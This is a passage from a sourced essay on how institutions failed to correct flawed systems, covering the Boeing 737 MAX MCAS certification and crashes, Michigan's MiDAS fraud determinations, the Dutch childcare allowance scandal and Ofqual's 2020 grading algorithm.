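In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. A similar concern came up in June 2016, after a test flight on which MCAS had worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the stabilizer, but Boeing's test pilots in particular discounted it.

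Another engineer asked whether it was a safety issue that MCAS could activate repeatedly. A colleague thought not, except that a pilot who kept fighting the software might "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", a stabilizer setting that forces the pilot to keep pulling or pushing on the controls. This is roughly what happened on both flights that crashed. When the FAA (2021) reviewed the aircraft, it listed MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second.

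Teal told the committee's staff that he had relied on the programme's engineers, none of whom he supervised. "None of them worked for me but all of them worked for me," he said. Others at Boeing knew that MCAS relied on one sensor and could activate repeatedly, but Teal said he did not know either fact when he approved the redesign.

### The pilots' reaction time

In assessing the danger, Boeing assumed that if MCAS wrongly pushed the nose down, the pilots would notice, recognise the problem and counteract it, if necessary by flipping two switches that cut electrical power to the stabilizer. US guidance assumes that pilots respond to such a failure within four seconds.

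The Boeing test pilot's "catastrophic" reaction time of more than ten seconds came from a simulator test in November 2012. Boeing's engineers repeated the finding in at least six internal documents on MCAS's requirements between 2015 and 2018. Boeing told the committee that it had no record of sharing any of them with the FAA and had not been required to.

A single simulator test cannot establish how fast most pilots react. The test also took place more than three years before the redesign, so it did not cover the more powerful version of MCAS. But a test pilot taking part in an MCAS test probably knew better what to look for than an airline pilot who had never heard of the system. The result should at least have prompted Boeing to test more pilots, and to repeat the tests on the redesigned version in 2016.

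The four-second assumption also fits a single, obvious failure better than the kind of failure that MCAS's design made possible. A false angle-of-attack reading affects other systems as well as MCAS. On a Lion Air flight the day before the first crash, the crew was also warned that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed, and a device called a stick shaker rattled the control column as if the aircraft were about to stall. Boeing told the FAA in December 2018 that, before certification, it had not used simulators to evaluate how a combination of failures leading to a false MCAS activation would affect pilots.

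The joint review's members doubted that the old standards on reaction time still suited aircraft in which one fault can set off several alarms, though Hart wrote that the standards had served the industry well for decades. They also recommended that designers remove hazards where possible, rather than rely mainly on pilots to protect against them.

### Manuals and simulator training

Pilots could not prepare for a fault in MCAS because they did not know the system existed. In 2012 Boeing's engineers sketched a cockpit indicator that would show when MCAS failed to activate, but the company never installed it. According to the minutes of a June 2013 meeting, presenting MCAS as a new function might bring "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing employees decided to describe it as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim.

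Within hours of the redesign's approval in March 2016, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew's operations manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials responsible learned of the redesign only after the Lion Air crash. The system they had agreed to leave out was milder than the one pilots would fly with. The committee's staff could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

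Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep the MAX looking familiar. The FAA grades the extra training pilots need for a new version of an aircraft from Level A, which requires only reading, to Level E. Boeing wanted Level B, which pilots could complete on a computer. In its December 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing promised a discount of at least US$1 million on each aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on 191 more, so the requirement could have cost Boeing between US$200 million and almost US$400 million from Southwest alone.

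Airlines had their own reasons to prefer Level B. They could keep one pool of pilots for old and new 737s, and some had no easy access to a simulator. Designing an aircraft that existing pilots can fly without much retraining is not improper, but because Boeing treated Level B as a design goal, any feature that pilots might have to practise threatened the programme. In 2013 an engineer suggested adding synthetic airspeed, a computed estimate that pilots can compare with the measured speed. Managers refused because of the cost and because it might have led to simulator training.

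Boeing announced in July 2014 that pilots of the previous model would not need a simulator course, two years before the FAA decided. In August 2016 the FAA provisionally approved Level B training and estimated that pilots could finish the course in about two hours, while Boeing had allowed for up to 16.

In March 2017 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 wrote to colleagues about simulator training: "Boeing will not allow that to happen." Later that year he talked at least one airline out of using it, and boasted that he had saved the company "a sick amount of $$$$".

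### How little reached the FAA

The FAA delegates some of its checks to employees of the manufacturer, known as authorized representatives, who confirm on its behalf that designs meet its rules. At least four of these representatives knew about the ten-second result, and none reported it to the FAA. Another representative agreed to the 2013 plan to play down MCAS. A representative had also raised the worries about faulty sensors, but only inside Boeing.

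In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39 per cent of the representatives who responded said they perceived "undue pressure", and 29 per cent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The pressure may have come partly from the schedule. Leverkuhn's team kept a countdown clock in a conference room, and in 2012 Boeing cut 2,000 hours from the tests of whether the aircraft's electronics still worked after changes.

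AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the joint review also found evidence of undue pressure and concluded that the FAA's limited involvement and inadequate awareness of MCAS had left it unable to assess Boeing's certification plans properly. The panel also thought the FAA had assigned too few specialists to the new design (Insurance Journal, 2019).

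The panel did not say whether the FAA should delegate such work at all. Delegation had a good safety record, with only one passenger death on a US airline in more than ten years before the review. Hart asked whether the system had become so bureaucratic that it stifled communication. On that view, the FAA might have caught the fault if the people who knew of it had been able to talk to FAA engineers. This seems too generous to Boeing, because its staff had discussed, in the emails on training, what the regulator would do if they described MCAS accurately.

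Boeing's staff did accept that there was a second fault, in the alert meant to tell MAX pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The software linked the alert to an optional display, so it did not work on the more than 80 per cent of aircraft whose owners had not bought the option. Boeing has blamed its software supplier, although Boeing itself tested the software in July 2015 and missed the problem.

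Boeing found the error in August 2017. It decided to delay the fix until 2020 so that the new software could arrive with the next version of the aircraft, and one of the authorized representatives consented. Staff prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it. A year after finding the error, Boeing gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as if it worked.

The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but because it was part of the approved design, Boeing had to supply it in working order. A working alert would have given the pilots no information about MCAS, but it might have led Lion Air's mechanics to the faulty sensor before the accident flight.

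### Lion Air's last two flights

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Bali, replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor of a Lion Air 737 MAX with a second-hand part that a repair company in Florida had rebuilt. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down while the two pilots struggled to hold it up. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat worked out what was happening and told them to use the cutout switches, and they landed safely.

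The captain recorded several of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches or the stabilizer. The next crew therefore did not know that the aircraft's nose had been forced down, or what had stopped it. On their flight on the morning of 29 October, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed after 13 minutes.

The earlier flight is good evidence that pilots could handle the fault, but it took a third pilot, who did not have to fly the aircraft, to recognise it. It was also the last chance to correct the problem through ordinary reporting. The crew used the aircraft's log to report the fault to the next crew, but their entry left out the most important item.

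### The months between the crashes

Boeing sent pilots a bulletin on 6 November, and on 7 November the FAA issued an emergency directive ordering airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on what to do when the stabilizer moves without a command. Neither document named MCAS. The FAA had mentioned it in a draft of the directive but deleted the reference. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some of them had asked, in a message it did not make public.

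In December, FAA analysts estimated that if MCAS was left as it was, there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of the fleet, killing over 2,900 people. The agency still allowed the aircraft to fly while Boeing worked on new software, and said during these months that it did not have the data to justify grounding it.

The estimate covered decades of flying, so an official might not have seen it as the overwhelming reason to ground the aircraft that it appears to be. If the fleet flew for 30 years, fifteen crashes would mean one every two years on average, and about 40 deaths in a typical five months. Fewer aircraft were in service in early 2019 than would be later, so the expected deaths for those months would be lower still. If Boeing could deliver a fix by the spring, it would prevent nearly all of the predicted deaths, and the agency had already told pilots what to do until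 then.

This arithmetic is only an illustration, and the argument has two weaknesses. Forty expected deaths, or even ten, is a high number for an industry in which US airlines had lost one passenger in a decade. The instructions to pilots also protected passengers only if the crew recognised the fault and responded in time. The FAA was again assuming that crews would do so, before anyone had established why that assumption had failed off Jakarta.

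In December, the FAA learned more that might have changed its mind. Boeing acknowledged in a briefing that it had not repeated its failure analysis after the redesign, and that it had never analysed the loss of one sensor followed by a false reading from the other. Boeing considered that sequence extremely improbable, although it had judged that a slow reaction to it was "potentially catastrophic". The FAA did not find that any of this broke its rules, and an agency that asks only whether a design complied does not have to act on alarming information like this.

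It is also unclear how widely the estimate circulated. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told the committee's staff in December 2019 that he was not familiar with its details. He could not recall speaking to Boeing about the MAX between the two crashes. But emails show that in January 2019 he and a senior Boeing manager planned a phone call about Lion Air. The staff could not establish whether the call took place.

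Boeing, meanwhile, still defended leaving MCAS out of the training material. In a letter to the FAA on 30 January 2019, it called its rationale "valid" and asserted that MCAS did not affect pilots' knowledge or skills, or the safety of the flight. It proposed Level A training on the system, which would only have required pilots to read about it. This looks like escalation of commitment, where people put more into a course of action because they have already chosen and defended it, though the prospect of simulator costs also remained.

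The FAA replied on 1 March that the changes might not qualify for Level A, and that Boeing's evaluation was "proceeding at risk". Nine days later, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa. The left sensor began to give false readings, MCAS activated four times in about six minutes, and the pilots could not regain control.

### Who grounded the aircraft

China, the European Union and Canada were among those that grounded the MAX before the United States did. The House committee's staff cite a Wall Street Journal report from 11 March, the day after the second crash, that the FAA had no current plans to ground the aircraft. The FAA ordered the grounding on 13 March, after noticing similarities between the two accidents.

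The FAA had certified the aircraft and spent four months explaining why it should keep flying, so grounding it also meant admitting that its own judgment had been wrong. Foreign regulators had less to defend, which may partly explain why they acted sooner. The FAA's three-day delay was still short compared with any in the Horizon or Robodebt cases.

The grounding showed that the previous winter's plan had been too optimistic. People had expected a simple software change to return the MAX to service quickly, but by September 2020 it had been grounded for 18 months and engineers had found further safety problems.

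### The case against the pilots and the airlines

Some people put more of the blame on the crews and the airlines' maintenance, and they have evidence for this. The Indonesian investigators' final report, published in October 2019, named mechanical problems, design problems and a lack of proper pilot training as major contributors, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). Molloy (2019), in *Lion Air Flight 610*, summarised the report's nine contributing factors and wrote that Boeing had set off the chain of events, but that the accident would not have happened without the other factors.

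Several of the errors had nothing to do with Boeing. The captain of the earlier flight left the most useful fact out of his report. The mechanic supplied photographs as evidence of his work on the sensor, but investigators found that they showed a different aircraft. The FAA later revoked the Florida repair company's certificate. The European Union banned Lion Air from its airspace from 2007 to 2016.

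The dispute over the Ethiopian crash is sharper. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) took part in that inquiry and commented on the draft report, complaining that the Ethiopian investigators had paid too little attention to human performance, meaning how the crew perceived the situation and responded to it. The Ethiopians published their final report in December 2022 without these comments, so the NTSB (2022) took the unusual step of releasing them on its own website. The NTSB (2023) published further objections to the findings in January.

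The American investigators had some reason for their complaint. By March 2019 the FAA's directive was four months old, so the Ethiopian crew had instructions that the Lion Air crew never received. The first officer had only 207 hours on the 737. The captain had more than 5,500, including 103 on the MAX, but he had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. Other airlines need to know why the instructions failed, and an inquiry that leaves this out is incomplete.

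Examining the crew's performance does not excuse MCAS. The same US agency had called in September 2019 for better flight testing of such systems. Both Lion Air pilots had thousands of hours on the 737. Dan Carey, then president of the pilots' union at American Airlines, told Congress that it was presumptuous to claim that US-trained pilots would have avoided the accidents. Chesley Sullenberger, who had landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, told the same hearing that pilots must be able to handle an unexpected emergency, but that manufacturers should first design aircraft without "inadvertent traps".

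The two explanations conflict less than their supporters suggest. If both crews responded too slowly or wrongly, then the assumption behind Boeing's hazard assessment was false, and the manufacturer and the regulator are responsible for making assumptions that hold for ordinary pilots on a bad day. Better maintenance and training would have made the accidents less likely, but one broken sensor could still have started the same sequence on any MAX.

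### The criminal case

In January 2021 the US Department of Justice charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two of its employees had intentionally misled the FAA about the changes to MCAS. The charge did not cover MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, the failure analysis that was not repeated, or the decision to keep the aircraft flying after the Lion Air crash.

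On the same day, the department filed a deferred prosecution agreement, agreeing not to pursue the charge if Boeing kept to certain terms. Boeing admitted responsibility for the acts described. Prosecutors had not consulted the families of the dead. When a representative of the Ethiopian Airlines families contacted the department in February 2020, officials said that Boeing was not under criminal investigation. They later called this a "regrettable and inadvertent internal miscommunication".

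The families asked a federal court in Texas to set the agreement aside. Judge Reed O'Connor held in October 2022 that they were crime victims under the law, and in February 2023 that the department had violated their right to confer. But he found that the violation resulted from a legal error, not bad faith, and that he had no power to change the agreement.

Prosecutors revived the case in May 2024, when they decided that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to set up an adequate programme to prevent and detect fraud. The Department of Justice's official chronology, *United States v. The Boeing Company*, records what followed. Boeing and the department proposed a guilty plea in July 2024, and the court rejected it that December. On 29 May 2025 they signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and the department asked the court to dismiss the charge. O'Connor dismissed it on 6 November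 2025, concluding that the department had not acted in bad faith and had given adequate reasons.

Some of the families then petitioned the federal appeals court, but in the Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), decided on 31 March, three judges refused their petitions. The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement no longer mattered because that agreement had ceased to bind anyone once Boeing breached it. They found that prosecutors had consulted the families about the 2025 agreement in a video call two weeks beforehand and had not misled them. The families also argued that dropping the case was against the public interest, but the judges said the law on victims' rights gave them no jurisdiction to review that question.

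The judges summarised the 2025 agreement as requiring Boeing to pay US$1.1 billion in fines and take remedial measures. In their account of the facts, they attributed the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to MCAS. No jury has considered the charge. If Boeing breaks the agreement, the Justice Department can bring the charge again, because the judges read the agreement as preserving any charge that was still within the time limit when the parties signed it.

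## Michigan's fraud software and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Two more government scandals make it less likely that the Post Office, the Australian departments and Boeing were just unusually bad at correcting their systems. They can't show how common such failures are, because investigators rarely study a system that somebody quietly repaired. The US state of Michigan used software to accuse tens of thousands of people of fraud. In the Netherlands, software helped officials choose which parents to check, but most of the harm came from a repayment rule that officials had adopted and judges upheld.

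### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency introduced MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software company FAST Enterprises built it and the consultancy CSG Government Solutions managed the project, but the agency set the rules for deciding who had committed fraud. Some of the people it accused sued, and in December 2020 a federal judge, David Lawson, described the process in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*:

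1. MiDAS compared a person's benefit claims with what employers had reported, and flagged any mismatch.
2. It sent the person a multiple-choice questionnaire. People who had chosen online correspondence had 10 days to answer, and everyone else had 14.
3. If no answer arrived in time, MiDAS recorded that the person had intentionally misled the agency.
4. If the person did answer, some of the options also produced a finding of intentional fraud, even if the person had said that the mistake was unintentional.
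5. MiDAS sent out notices of the decision. If the person did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded the money, and the agency could then take it from tax refunds and wages.

The agency accused people of lying on purpose, but Lawson noted that MiDAS had no programming that could determine whether they had. It treated a failure to reply as proof of intent. Many people had ordinary reasons for not replying, because the system also decided old cases, some dating back to 2007, according to the magazine Government Technology. Someone who had found work years earlier might have moved or stopped checking the agency's website.

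People had to repay the benefits plus a penalty of two or four times the overpayment, depending on whether the overpayment reached US$500. Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. Nearly a year later, after a former employer alleged that she had left her job voluntarily, an examiner opened a fraud case and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She didn't answer, and in May 2015 the agency charged her US$7,095 in benefits and US$28,380 in penalties. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer seeking benefits. She later filed for bankruptcy, and in January 2017 the agency went to court to stop the bankruptcy from cancelling the debt. It reconsidered her case about a month later.

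MiDAS also had a fault that Robodebt later repeated. On CSG's advice, the agency averaged people's earnings, in its case over a quarter, when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied usable figures. Australia began its Robodebt pilot 18 months after Michigan switched MiDAS on.

### Why nobody in the agency stopped it sooner

CSG wanted the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the consequences were so harsh. But it also recommended that MiDAS only propose decisions for an examiner to review, and that the questionnaire make the accusation clearer. The agency did neither. Its new questionnaire even left out the old form's warning that not replying would lead to a finding of fraud.

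The examiner's review might not have helped much anyway. Under CSG's proposal, examiners would have needed a manager's approval only when they disagreed with the computer, so those with many cases would have had a reason to agree.

Lawson examined what the managers knew in a later opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, on whether the claims should go to trial. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who ran the agency's policy group, testified that he had advised against the rules for finding fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". As a defendant, he had an interest in saying so, and the court could not tell whether he had advised the agency's director, Sharon Moffett-Massey, or her predecessor. He had not reviewed whether averaging people's earnings was legal. Moffett-Massey said she had not been aware of any "issues" with the system, despite the bad press.

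Many of the accused complained, but often to people who could not help. If someone called the collections unit to dispute a finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not allow transfers between its toll-free numbers. The head of the unit had no power to stop collection. Staff who prepared files for bankruptcy cases did not check whether the fraud findings were right.

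In August 2015 some staff told Moffett-Massey that the system was finding fraud too often, and she had its automatic fraud decisions turned off. The following month the US Department of Labor wrote to her that an automated system is not allowed to make such decisions. She replied that her staff had searched the rules and found no such limit. In November the department formally found that the practice had broken federal regulations.

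Michigan's agency stopped making automatic decisions after 22 months, which was quick compared with Horizon or Robodebt, but it kept defending the method and collecting the debts. In July 2016 it was still taking money from Kristen Mendyk, another plaintiff. Employees got the software switched off, but reopening the old cases took federal officials, a congressman and a lawsuit.

### What the 93 per cent figure measures

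In December 2016 Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that 93 per cent of the fraud findings the agency had re-examined were wrong, and that Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, was calling for a review of all the findings. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the underlying numbers. The system had flagged 53,633 cases, and the agency had found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 it had reviewed. The agency seems to have started with cases that the computer had decided alone, so the 93 per cent figure should not be applied to all 53,633.

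The complete review, which ended in August 2017, covered 62,784 cases. According to *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned*, published by the Small Business Association of Michigan, the agency reversed 85 per cent of the 40,195 findings that MiDAS had made alone and 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which MiDAS had started the case and then referred it to an investigator. The error rate was much lower in cases with human involvement but still very high, probably in part because staff could decide cases using the same rules as the software.

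A reversal did not always mean that the person was innocent. Partway through the review, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reported in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) that 72 per cent of the latest reversals involved averaged wages, a method the Department of Labor had disallowed. The agency reversed these findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures, which employers were often slow to do, so some people who had worked while claiming probably benefited. Mendyk accepted that she had reported the wrong wages but called it a mistake. In 2017 she signed a court settlement that admitted fraud and required her to pay US$6,793.70, down from the US$32,748 the agency had originally demanded. The agency had nonetheless declared that all these people had committed fraud, without the evidence it needed to tell which of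 them had.

### The Michigan lawsuits

The first federal lawsuit sought to stop the practice. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced a settlement in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases* (2017) and said it was reviewing about 50,000 cases. The state also agreed to suspend collection. Michigan later passed a law against finding fraud solely from discrepancies identified by a computer. By August 2017 the agency was refunding more than US$20.8 million.

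Cahoo, Mendyk and others sought damages, which proved much harder. In 2019 a federal appeals court allowed one claim to continue, that the state had taken people's property without due process (fair notice and a chance to be heard). But the district court then refused to let the plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone MiDAS had accused, and dismissed the claims against most of the officials.

In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled in favour of the last two officials in the case, Moffett-Massey and Geskey. US officials are personally liable in such cases only if they violate "clearly established" law. Earlier cases clearly prohibited a state from cutting off someone's current benefits without a hearing. But the four remaining plaintiffs had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency accused them. The agency took their money months or years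 later, after sending notices that explained how to appeal. The majority found no precedent that made this clearly unlawful, so it did not decide whether the notices violated the Constitution. Claims against two contractors were still pending.

This legal test tends to protect officials who introduce new procedures, because fewer precedents cover those procedures. But the same court had held in 2019 that using a computer made no difference to the rule on current benefits, so new technology does not by itself give officials immunity.

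In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court opened another route through the state's own courts. It ruled in a separate MiDAS case that, in most circumstances, people can sue the state for money if a state officer violates their rights under the Michigan constitution. This summary comes from *State Constitutional Violations by Unemployment Agency* by the ACLU of Michigan, a civil liberties group that had urged the court to rule this way.

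### The Dutch all-or-nothing rule

The Dutch childcare allowance, which began in 2005, pays part of parents' childcare costs, and parents pay the rest. The tax administration's benefits office pays the allowance in advance and checks claims later. The main source on what went wrong is the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the report of a parliamentary committee that questioned ministers and senior officials under oath.

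If the tax office found that a parent had not paid part of the contribution, or that a signature was missing, it reclaimed the allowance for the entire year, which the parent had already spent on childcare. A legal scholar, Professor Marseille, gave the committee an example in which a parent receives €10,000 and can't account for 10 per cent of the contribution. Under a proportionate rule, that parent would have owed €1,000, but the tax office demanded all €10,000. Parents on the lowest incomes received the largest allowances, so they faced the largest debts.

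People who owed the tax office money could normally ask to pay what they could afford for two years. The office refused this if it thought a parent's debt came from malice or gross negligence. Those parents had to repay everything in 24 equal instalments, about €417 a month in Marseille's example, and the office could seize their cars or force the sale of their homes. It treated between 25,000 and 35,000 people this way from 2012 to 2019. In a random check of these cases in 2020, 94 per cent did not meet current standards. Some failed only because nobody had recorded a proper reason, so the parents in those cases were not necessarily honest.

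The law did not require the all-or-nothing rule. In 2009 the tax office asked the State Advocate, the government's lawyer, what to do about parents who had paid no contribution. He advised lowering the allowance case by case, although he thought the stricter approach was "arguable". The tax office chose the stricter approach, and the Council of State, the highest administrative court, upheld it. The office then extended it to administrative errors.

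From then on, officials cited the court as the reason they could not change. In late 2012 Frans Weekers, the junior finance minister, wanted parents in one case to pay only the missing contributions. After another Council of State ruling that December, his officials told him the law left no alternative, and he gave in. Marseille told the committee that the court would probably have accepted a milder rule if the tax office had adopted one. Another law professor, Zijlstra, doubted this because the judges had treated the strict reading as binding. But in October 2019 the Council of State abandoned that reading without any change in the law, which makes Marseille's view more plausible.

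Parliament is partly responsible. In 2004 the Council of State, which also advises on bills, recommended a clause that would let officials make exceptions in extreme cases. The cabinet rejected it, arguing in effect that the benefits office had to run like a machine, and parliament passed the law without the clause.

### The risk model and how much harm it did

In 2013 the Dutch media reported that a Bulgarian gang had used fake addresses to claim housing and healthcare benefits. The scheme did not involve childcare allowance, but the government responded by tightening checks on all benefits. The tax office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that amount every year by reducing incorrect payments.

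A risk-classification model flagged suspect applications, which staff then checked by hand. The model learned from past applications that officials had marked as correct or incorrect, and it used several dozen indicators, including whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. In 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Agency found that the model had used nationality in an improper and discriminatory way, at least between March 2016 and October 2018. NL Times' *Top officials lied in childcare allowance scandal investigation* (2021) reports that the tax office also used dual nationality to select possible fraudsters.

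Most of the Dutch harm came from the law and from officials. The model did not set the repayment rule or label anyone malicious. The tax office adopted the rule in 2009, before it had a computer system that could check claims on a large scale. It also suspected some parents only because they used a particular childcare provider. In 2014 it stopped payments to 232 families who used the same childminding agency, in a case officials called CAF 11. Officials had concluded that there was no evidence of fraud at the agency, but they kept treating the parents as suspects. Senior officials assumed, without data, that 80 per cent of the parents in such groups were in the wrong.

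The model's share of the harm is hard to measure, partly because it was outside the committee's remit. Discriminatory selection is wrong even if the check finds nothing. Because of the all-or-nothing rule, a check that found a missing signature could cost a family a year's allowance. If officials marked applications with such small errors as incorrect, the model would also have learned to flag people who made paperwork mistakes, though the committee did not establish whether this happened. Software had also harmed parents earlier. Until 2011 the tax office's computer system was so poor that it sometimes checked claims five years after paying them, when parents had much more to repay.

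### Isolated cases and the 2017 memo

Warnings about the harm to parents reached Dutch ministers from 2012 onwards, but each seemed to concern one childcare provider. The problem went uncorrected mainly because these warnings were not put together. The committee found that ministers had a "blind spot" for the scale of the problem. When they left office, they told their successors little about it. Two ministries also shared responsibility. In late 2014 tax officials suggested reclaiming only unpaid contributions, but officials at the Ministry of Social Affairs, which was responsible for childcare policy, did not want a change, and neither minister pursued it.

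The clearest internal warning came in March 2017 from Ms Palmen, a technical coordinator at the benefits office. After four months of research into CAF 11, she set out the office's errors in a memo and recommended compensation. The managers who had commissioned the memo discussed it the next day and decided to keep investigating the parents individually. Nobody filed it with the records of their meetings, though it should have been. That August the National Ombudsman recommended apologies and compensation. The benefits director did not mention the memo when he briefed ministers on the Ombudsman's report. He later said that the office was already doing what the Ombudsman wanted, and that this covered Palmen's points.

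A month after the Ombudsman's report, the junior finance minister, Eric Wiebes, told parliament there was no evidence that parents had suffered unnecessarily. He later called this answer "idiotic". His successor, Menno Snel, also thought CAF 11 was an isolated case that the tax office had dealt with. The memo resurfaced in June 2019, when officials included it in a briefing for Snel but left it out of the next version. Parliament received it in October 2020 without its most important passages. It received the full memo only that December, after someone had read the missing passages aloud at a hearing.

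### Who forced the Dutch government to change

Most of the pressure for correction came from outsiders. Ms González Pérez, a lawyer for CAF 11 parents, had won an appeal at the Council of State by March 2017, but the tax office responded with another request for information. She took the matter to the MP Pieter Omtzigt, who questioned ministers about it for years. Questions from journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws led Snel to decide in June 2019 that the CAF 11 parents deserved compensation. Even then he waited for an advisory committee, and he let the tax office keep forcing parents in similar cases to pay until parliament insisted in November that it stop. The government ended the all-or-nothing rule in December 2019, two months after the Council of State had abandoned it.

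By Christmas Eve that year, 280 of the 287 CAF 11 parents had received compensation. Redress for the much larger group of parents in other cases was still under way when the committee published its report on 17 December 2020. The committee blamed parliament and the courts as well as the tax office, and wrote that the parents "never had a chance".

A minister had already quit over the scandal in 2019, according to *Dutch committee issues scathing report into benefit system* (2020), an Associated Press story carried by ClickOnDetroit. Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, although most ministers stayed on as caretakers. Parliament then set up a second inquiry, described in the Dutch House of Representatives' *Parliamentary committee of inquiry into Fraud Policy and Public Service Provision*, to examine how the government's fight against fraud affected people more widely. The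 inquiry published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024.

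## England's 2020 exam grades: a faulty algorithm withdrawn in four days

The Dutch government kept its all-or-nothing rule for ten years, but in August 2020 the British government withdrew a faulty grading algorithm four days after students in England got their results from it. The regulator that built the algorithm had also been warned about its design and kept it anyway, so greater openness to criticism doesn't explain the quick withdrawal.

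Most English students heading for university take A-level exams at about 18, and universities make offers that depend on the grades. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the coronavirus pandemic. Roger Taylor, who chaired the exam regulator Ofqual, later told MPs that it had advised ministers to hold exams with students spaced apart or, failing that, to delay them. Calculating grades without exams was its third choice, according to the Education Committee's *Oral evidence* (2020). Ministers chose calculated grades anyway. Gavin Williamson, the Education Secretary, decided to base these on teachers' judgements and other data such as students' earlier results, as he recounted in Parallel Parliament's *Awarding of Qualifications* (2020). He also wanted the spread of grades to resemble that of other years, and Ofqual designed the method.

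### How the model set a grade

Ofqual asked schools to predict the grade each student would most likely have got in each subject, and to rank the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why Ofqual did not award the predicted grades. Those grades would have raised the share of A*, the top grade, from 7.7 to 13.9 per cent in a single year, and almost all the teachers Ofqual interviewed had predicted how their students would do on a good day. Research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades. Ofqual therefore used the ranking and ignored the predictions for most classes.

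The model worked in four stages:

1. It took the grades that the school's students had got in the subject over the previous three years.
2. It compared those students' results in GCSEs, the exams that students take at about 16, with the results of this year's class. If this year's class was stronger or weaker, it raised or lowered the expected grades.
3. It gave out the expected grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.
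4. It moved the grade boundaries nationally, to bring each subject's results close to a statistical prediction.

In the second stage, Ofqual applied the formula P = c + r(q − p) to each grade in turn. c is the percentage of the school's earlier students who got that grade or better, and p is the percentage expected from their GCSE results if the school were typical. q is the same expectation for this year's class. The factor r reduces the adjustment when some students' GCSE records are missing.

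Ofqual illustrated the calculation with a class of 35. Of the school's earlier students, 42.7 per cent had got a B or better, compared with the 38.3 per cent expected from their GCSEs. The expected figure for the 2020 class was 43.7 per cent. With r at 0.89, P comes to 47.5 per cent, so the top 17 students in the ranking get at least a B.

### A strong student at a weak school

An invented example shows how this could affect one student. Over three years, 60 students with middling GCSE results took a subject at one school, and none got better than a B. Nineteen of this year's 20 students are like them, but the other has much better GCSE results, and her teacher expects her to get an A.

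In the national figures that Ofqual used as an illustration, 6.7 per cent of students in the fifth of ten GCSE bands got an A or better, compared with 44.8 per cent in the second band, which includes this student. Having her in the class of 20 therefore raises its expected share of A grades by 38.1 divided by 20, or about 1.9 percentage points. That is 0.38 of a student, which the model rounds down to zero, so she gets a B.

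A student from the top band would add 0.72 of an A, which rounds up to one, but only 0.36 of an A*, which rounds down to zero. She could not get an A* at this stage, although 36 per cent of students with GCSEs like hers got one nationally. The final stage might still raise the grade of a student close to a boundary, but that adjustment did not depend on her own work.

Like Robodebt's averaging, this was a fault in the specification, which used a prediction about a group to decide an individual's result. Taylor explained the problem to MPs using the example of 1,000 students who each have an 80 per cent chance of an A. In a normal year, about 200 of them would miss it in the exam. The model in effect chose the 200 without an exam, and each of them could reasonably feel like an A student who had never had the chance to prove it.

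Ofqual had tested the model on 2019 data. In 51 of 55 A-level subjects, it put more than 90 per cent of students within one grade of their real result. This is a lenient measure, because a student can lose a university place over a single grade. The test also assumed that schools had ranked their students correctly.

### Small classes and private schools

Ofqual knew that a school's past results are a poor guide to how a very small class will do, so it relied on teachers' predictions for those classes. It measured class size by the harmonic mean, a type of average, of the 2020 entries and the total for earlier years. When this figure was below 5, students got their predicted grades. Above 15, grades came from the model alone, and in between Ofqual blended the two.

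For a school that entered the same number of students every year and had three years of records, this average is one and a half times the yearly number. A class of three therefore got its teachers' grades. Those grades had 90 per cent of the weight in a class of four and none in a class of ten. In Latin, which schools mostly teach in tiny classes, the share of A grades or better was 19.7 percentage points above the statistical prediction, compared with 0.4 points in maths.

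Overall, Ofqual lowered 39.1 per cent of the grades that teachers had predicted, or about 281,000 of them, and raised 2.2 per cent. Most of the lowered grades fell by one grade and 3.5 per cent fell by two or more. The national results still rose, with 2.4 percentage points more grades at A or above than in 2019, but the gains varied between types of school:

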